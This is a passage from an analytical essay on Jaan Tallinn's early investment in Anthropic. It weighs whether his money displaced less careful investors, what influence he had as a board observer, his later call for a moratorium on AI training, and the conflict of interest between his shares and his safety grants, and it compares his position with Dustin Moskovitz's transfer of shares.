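Another problem is that the investor Tallinn displaces still has the money and may put it into a rival lab. If other funding would have arrived six months later, Tallinn's investment also gave the company a six-month head start.

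The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic could have raised its 2021 Series A without Tallinn, who led the round. According to Forbes.kz, Amodei approached other potential investors as well as Tallinn. Amodei had also been central to OpenAI's work on large language models, which would have made it easier to raise money. Anthropic's announcement of the round named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the investors.

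But it also named Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with risks from new technology. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led the next round, was another large donor to AI safety. So a good deal of Anthropic's early money came from people who already worried about AI. The founders may have turned down less careful investors, in which case displacement worked, or few such investors may have been interested yet.

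Anthropic could probably have replaced most of Tallinn's money, perhaps after some delay. It is less likely that he added nothing, because he led the round and a lead investor's commitment often encourages others to invest.

Tallinn may have supplied nearly half of Anthropic's Series A, which fits badly with his statement to Hsu that he is "always like a small investor". His reported $60 million is less than a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic has raised since, but a company depends on its investors far more when it is new and has no revenue than when it is large.

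In the April 2026 interview, Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis had once planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, came along. He had backed DeepMind before he backed Anthropic, so by his own account his later investment helped undermine DeepMind's strategy. But OpenAI came first and may have been enough to ruin the plan by itself.

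### What can an observer change?

As a board observer, Tallinn had formal access to Anthropic but almost no formal power, and his stake is far too small to control the company. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, a separate trust controls the board.

Informal influence is harder to measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports complaints from investors that Amodei ignores even very experienced advisers. In one meeting with investors and advisers, he rejected a proposal for a cheerful publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, on the grounds that the stakes were existential. A safety-minded investor might welcome that answer, but Amodei could also ignore investors' advice about safety.

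The most promising example of influence is the board seat that Tallinn wanted for Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser joined the board and served until 2024. Tallinn may not deserve all the credit, because Moskovitz, another investor, funded Muehlhauser's employer. Board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Muehlhauser's presence changed any decision.

Other cases are weaker:

- **The first Claude chatbot.** Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released it much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. He did not say that he had anything to do with the delay.
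- **The pause letter.** Tallinn's own institute organised it, and Anthropic still didn't sign.
- **Mythos.** Hsu asked whether Tallinn had helped persuade Anthropic to hold the model back. "Not directly," he replied. He explained that each stakeholder has less of a voice as the board grows, and that it is hard to keep up with the company from outside the Bay Area.

Tallinn doesn't claim more than this. When Hsu asked in 2024 whether he went to Anthropic's offices and told Amodei to stop, he said he didn't try "because that wouldn't work". In 2026 he said he couldn't make any of the companies do something it didn't want to do.

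There is better evidence that Tallinn changed safety work at Faculty, where his cryptocurrency helped pay for new safety staff, according to Kahn. But that was a gift for a particular purpose, which he could have made without owning shares.

Tallinn didn't need shares to get regular meetings at OpenAI either. But by April 2026, he had not spoken to Sam Altman, its chief executive, for about two years. Owning part of a company may help maintain such contacts, though one lapsed relationship is weak evidence of that.

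### From persuasion to a moratorium

Tallinn has gradually put more of his effort into changing the rules for every company. In 2024 he told Hsu that he was moving from funding safety research towards more direct action, including support for legislation. His proposals included certified data centres, liability laws and a global off switch. By April 2026 he thought efforts to shape regulation had made little progress with the current American administration, so he was turning to building public demand for rules.

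In early December he went further in a BBC interview. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI did not remain under human control. Because AI was helping to build more AI, he said, "that process needs to stop". He wanted a moratorium on training, but people could keep using current models.

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, appeared on the same programme and rejected calls for a British law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, and thought that a legal duty to have them independently tested before release would be counterproductive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something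 any one country could pass’*).

Tallinn and Reynolds agree that one country can't solve the problem alone. Tallinn had told Hsu that a pause would need international coordination, including with China. They differ more over how much power countries such as Britain have. Reynolds worries that the companies could cut them off. Tallinn thinks countries outside the United States and China have most of the world's people and economic resources, and could bargain effectively if their governments understood the danger. The Labour MP Liam Byrne is closer to Tallinn, arguing that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

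A moratorium would also need a workable definition of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as coding. Replying that month to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that limiting only how well a model predicts text would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. A complete halt would avoid this loophole. Semafor's reporter had objected more broadly to Tallinn's 2023 proposal for a computing cap, saying that governments may be unable to enforce any limit if dangerous AI can eventually run on a laptop.

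### The conflict of interest

Even if Tallinn's reasons for investing were sound, he would still have a conflict of interest. He gets richer if Anthropic does well, and he funds organisations that test AI models or campaign for laws that would affect the company.

A grantee might soften a criticism of Anthropic even if Tallinn never asks and nobody acts dishonestly. Grantees also share a reason to want the company to prosper, because most of Tallinn's wealth is in its shares. But a reputation for going easy on Anthropic would damage an evaluator's credibility, and many people at these organisations took their jobs because they fear what companies like Anthropic are building.

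Tallinn recognises part of the problem. He told Hsu that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. A director has a legal duty to the company, so refusing the seat spared him from owing loyalty to both organisations, but it did not remove his financial interest. In the same interview he named financial interest as the most obvious reason why some people dismiss the dangers of AI.

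One defence is that SFF's recommenders, rather than Tallinn alone, evaluate the applicants. This makes it harder for him to favour Anthropic unnoticed, but he still has the final say on his grants. The usual safeguard, having evaluators stand aside when they have ties to an applicant, would not solve the problem either, because the financial interest is the donor's and is in a company the applicants may be judging.

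His choice of grantees is better evidence. MIRI, which got SFF's largest matching pledge of 2025, campaigns for an international treaty on AI. A donor trying to protect Anthropic's growth would be unlikely to support it. But this doesn't show how he treats organisations with narrower criticisms, such as those that test particular models.

Tallinn's call for a moratorium also probably goes against his financial interest, since much of Anthropic's value depends on models it has yet to train. But the company could keep selling its current models while saving the cost of training new ones, and its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Dina notes that some people see the industry's calls for rules as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead.

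Tallinn's praise for the Trump administration is harder to explain as self-interest. In the BBC interview he welcomed its decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which cost Anthropic potential sales without restricting everyone else in the same way. His praise is good evidence that he means what he says about the danger, though it can't show whether his grantees feel free to criticise Anthropic.

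### What Moskovitz did with the shares

The closest comparison to Tallinn is Dustin Moskovitz, another early Anthropic investor and board observer who gives heavily to AI safety. In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them on the public market. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes the New York Times report on the move, in which a spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Press estimates still count Tallinn's Anthropic shares as part of his personal fortune.

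Moskovitz also criticised Anthropic on the day it went public. He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In his BBC interview about two weeks later, Tallinn went further by calling for training to stop, but Moskovitz was more direct about Anthropic itself. Their unease is part of a wider quarrel, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

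Moskovitz was still accused of a conflict of interest after moving the shares. In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) claimed on X that the shares were in Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and had grown in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argued that METR could not judge Anthropic independently because organisations that fund METR depend on those shares. His post does not show that METR changed any finding to help Anthropic, and it is about Moskovitz's foundation, not SFF.

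A transfer like Moskovitz's would still benefit Tallinn's grantees. A donor can't normally take back shares given to a charity, so the charity would keep the money even if Tallinn changed his mind about giving it away. But the charity would have a financial interest in Anthropic until it sold the shares.

The displacement argument is a much weaker reason for Tallinn to keep his shares now than it was for him to buy them in 2021. When he bought new shares in the Series A, his money went to Anthropic. If he sells them on the stock exchange, the buyers will probably care less about safety than he does, but their money will go to him, not the company. He would give up some influence, but by his own account he has little left. Once his lock-up allows it, selling gradually and giving the money away would fit his stated reasons for investing better than keeping the shares.
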